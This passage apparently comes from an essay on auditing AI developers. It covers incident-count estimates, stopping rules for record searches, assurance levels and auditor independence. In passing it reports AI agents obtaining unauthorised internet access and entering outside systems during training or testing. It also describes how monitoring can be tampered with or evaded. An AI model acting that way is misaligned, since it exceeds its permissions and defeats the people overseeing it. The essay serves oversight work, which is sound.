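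Mistakes in matching can push the estimate the other way. If the two sides describe two shared incidents so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 6 and the estimate rises to about 33. If another company's agents caused the two incidents that only outsiders found, those incidents don't belong in the calculation, and removing them lowers the estimate to 20.

Nobody can do this calculation for OpenAI without the company's own count. Casar had asked how many times its models obtained unauthorised internet access during training or testing. He complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply mentioned activities in May and June in a footnote but did not describe or count them.

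### Deciding when to stop

A litigant can stop searching after finding one decisive memo, but an auditor who must count incidents should keep searching while they could still plausibly find something that would change the conclusion.

It is best to set the stopping rule before the search begins. Otherwise, the investigator may stop when the results happen to suit the company, the client or the budget. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria of an evaluation before anyone knows the results. For a search, the investigator might agree to stop when all of these are true:

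- The team has searched every record system on the data map or listed it as excluded.
- Measured recall has reached an agreed level, such as 80%.
- The team has traced every credible outside report to a record or explained why it could not.
- A second method, tried on part of the collection, finds nothing serious that the first one missed.

The last condition matters because falling returns can be misleading. If a team finds 9, 4, 1 and 0 new incidents in four successive weeks, it may have found nearly all the incidents, or only those its filter can recognise.

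If a court deadline or a lack of money ends the search before it has met every condition, the investigator should report which conditions it did not meet.

### Levels of assurance

Auditors in other fields usually offer either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the company's statement was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude that the statement is right in all material respects.

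Suppose a developer claims to have disclosed every incident in which its agents broke into an outside system. An auditor might give limited assurance after reading the incident tracker and interviewing the people who maintain it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also need to measure the recall of the developer's search and compare the results with outside records.

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how well the company did, so even at the highest level an auditor could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

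| Level | Access | Treatment of deception | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Auditors take company statements largely at face value | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to model internals, samples of logs, past incidents and staff | Auditors rely mainly on direct evidence but assume no active deception | Long-running concealment and problems in areas nobody sampled |
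| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to models and authority to examine any system or decision | Auditors expect to detect most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous monitoring, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Auditors assume that a well-resourced company may be trying to deceive them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

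In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They admitted that some professions would not count AAL-1 work as an audit.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit any of these levels well. The investigators read far more internal transcripts than AAL-1 requires, but they had only six days on site and had to keep to dates OpenAI set. Anyone describing such work should therefore say what the investigators could see and what they assumed, instead of giving only the nearest level.

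### Cost, security and independence

Developers can reasonably object to paying several million dollars a year for an audit at the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues accept that lower levels are enough where mistakes would do less harm, and they expect automation to reduce some costs. Checking outside evidence is much cheaper. Small groups of researchers and volunteers used public information to find the wiki and the Education Department requests, and Transluce published its data for others to search. An auditor can justifiably narrow its search to limit costs, provided it reports what it left out.

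Security is a stronger objection, because auditors who can read everything could leak it, or someone could steal it from them. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry secrets from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and dividing sensitive material among them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested technology that lets outsiders evaluate a model inside a protected computing environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A supervised room is probably enough for most documents and logs.

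The objection about independence is the hardest to answer. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that OpenAI has full discretion over METR's access and that METR wants to keep that access.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and that payment not depend on the findings. They add that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still want the next contract. Other professions often consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors might struggle to stay below that share. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain work from the proposal, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

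Auditors would still depend on developers for access even if someone else paid them. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still worried about discouraging future invitations. A legal right of access would help more. Until auditors have one, researchers who use public records provide a useful second check because they don't need an invitation, although they can't see inside the company.

### Reporting what was left out

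Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The report should list anything the auditor excluded and explain why, such as lack of time or a refusal of access. For a search of records, it should also give the search population, the methods, the measured recall and the number of serious cases that reviewers could not decide.

Wijk and colleagues listed the dates covered by their report on OpenAI directly beneath its title, next to their statement on redactions. A list of refused requests would also have been useful. Two weeks after the report came out, Blumenthal was still asking OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators any information they requested.

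Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without good reason. Financial auditors usually respond more cautiously. They qualify their opinion if they can't examine something important, and decline to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. That seems the better default for auditing AI developers, because a refusal may result from concealment, a privacy law or a badly drafted request. The auditor should still report the company's reason so that readers can judge it.

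The report should also list the events that would reopen the search. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assurance lapse or fall to a lower level when its assumptions no longer hold. This should happen if a new transcript store is found, a witness corrects a statement, or a credible outside source reports a missed incident.

A short statement for an imaginary developer might read:

> We looked for runs between 1 January and 30 June 2026 in which an agent entered an outside system without permission. We searched 14 of the developer's 17 transcript stores. Before we began, the developer had deleted one of the other three under its normal retention rules. It refused us access to another, citing a customer contract that we have not seen. We ran out of time to search the third, which holds about 2 million transcripts. An outside tester also declined to give us its copies, and we did not search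 personal phones or any runs after 30 June. We planted 50 test transcripts, and our search found 40 of them (80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%). This figure does not cover the missing stores or types of incident that we did not plant. We found 20 incidents. Outside researchers had separately found 10, of which 8 were among our 20. This overlap suggests a total of about 25, but the true number is probably higher because both searches were more likely to find conspicuous cases. The developer removed two technical passages from the public version of this report but did not change this statement. A regulator has the full text. We will reopen the search if the developer finds another store, if the tester releases its transcripts, or if anyone credibly reports an incident from this period that we missed.
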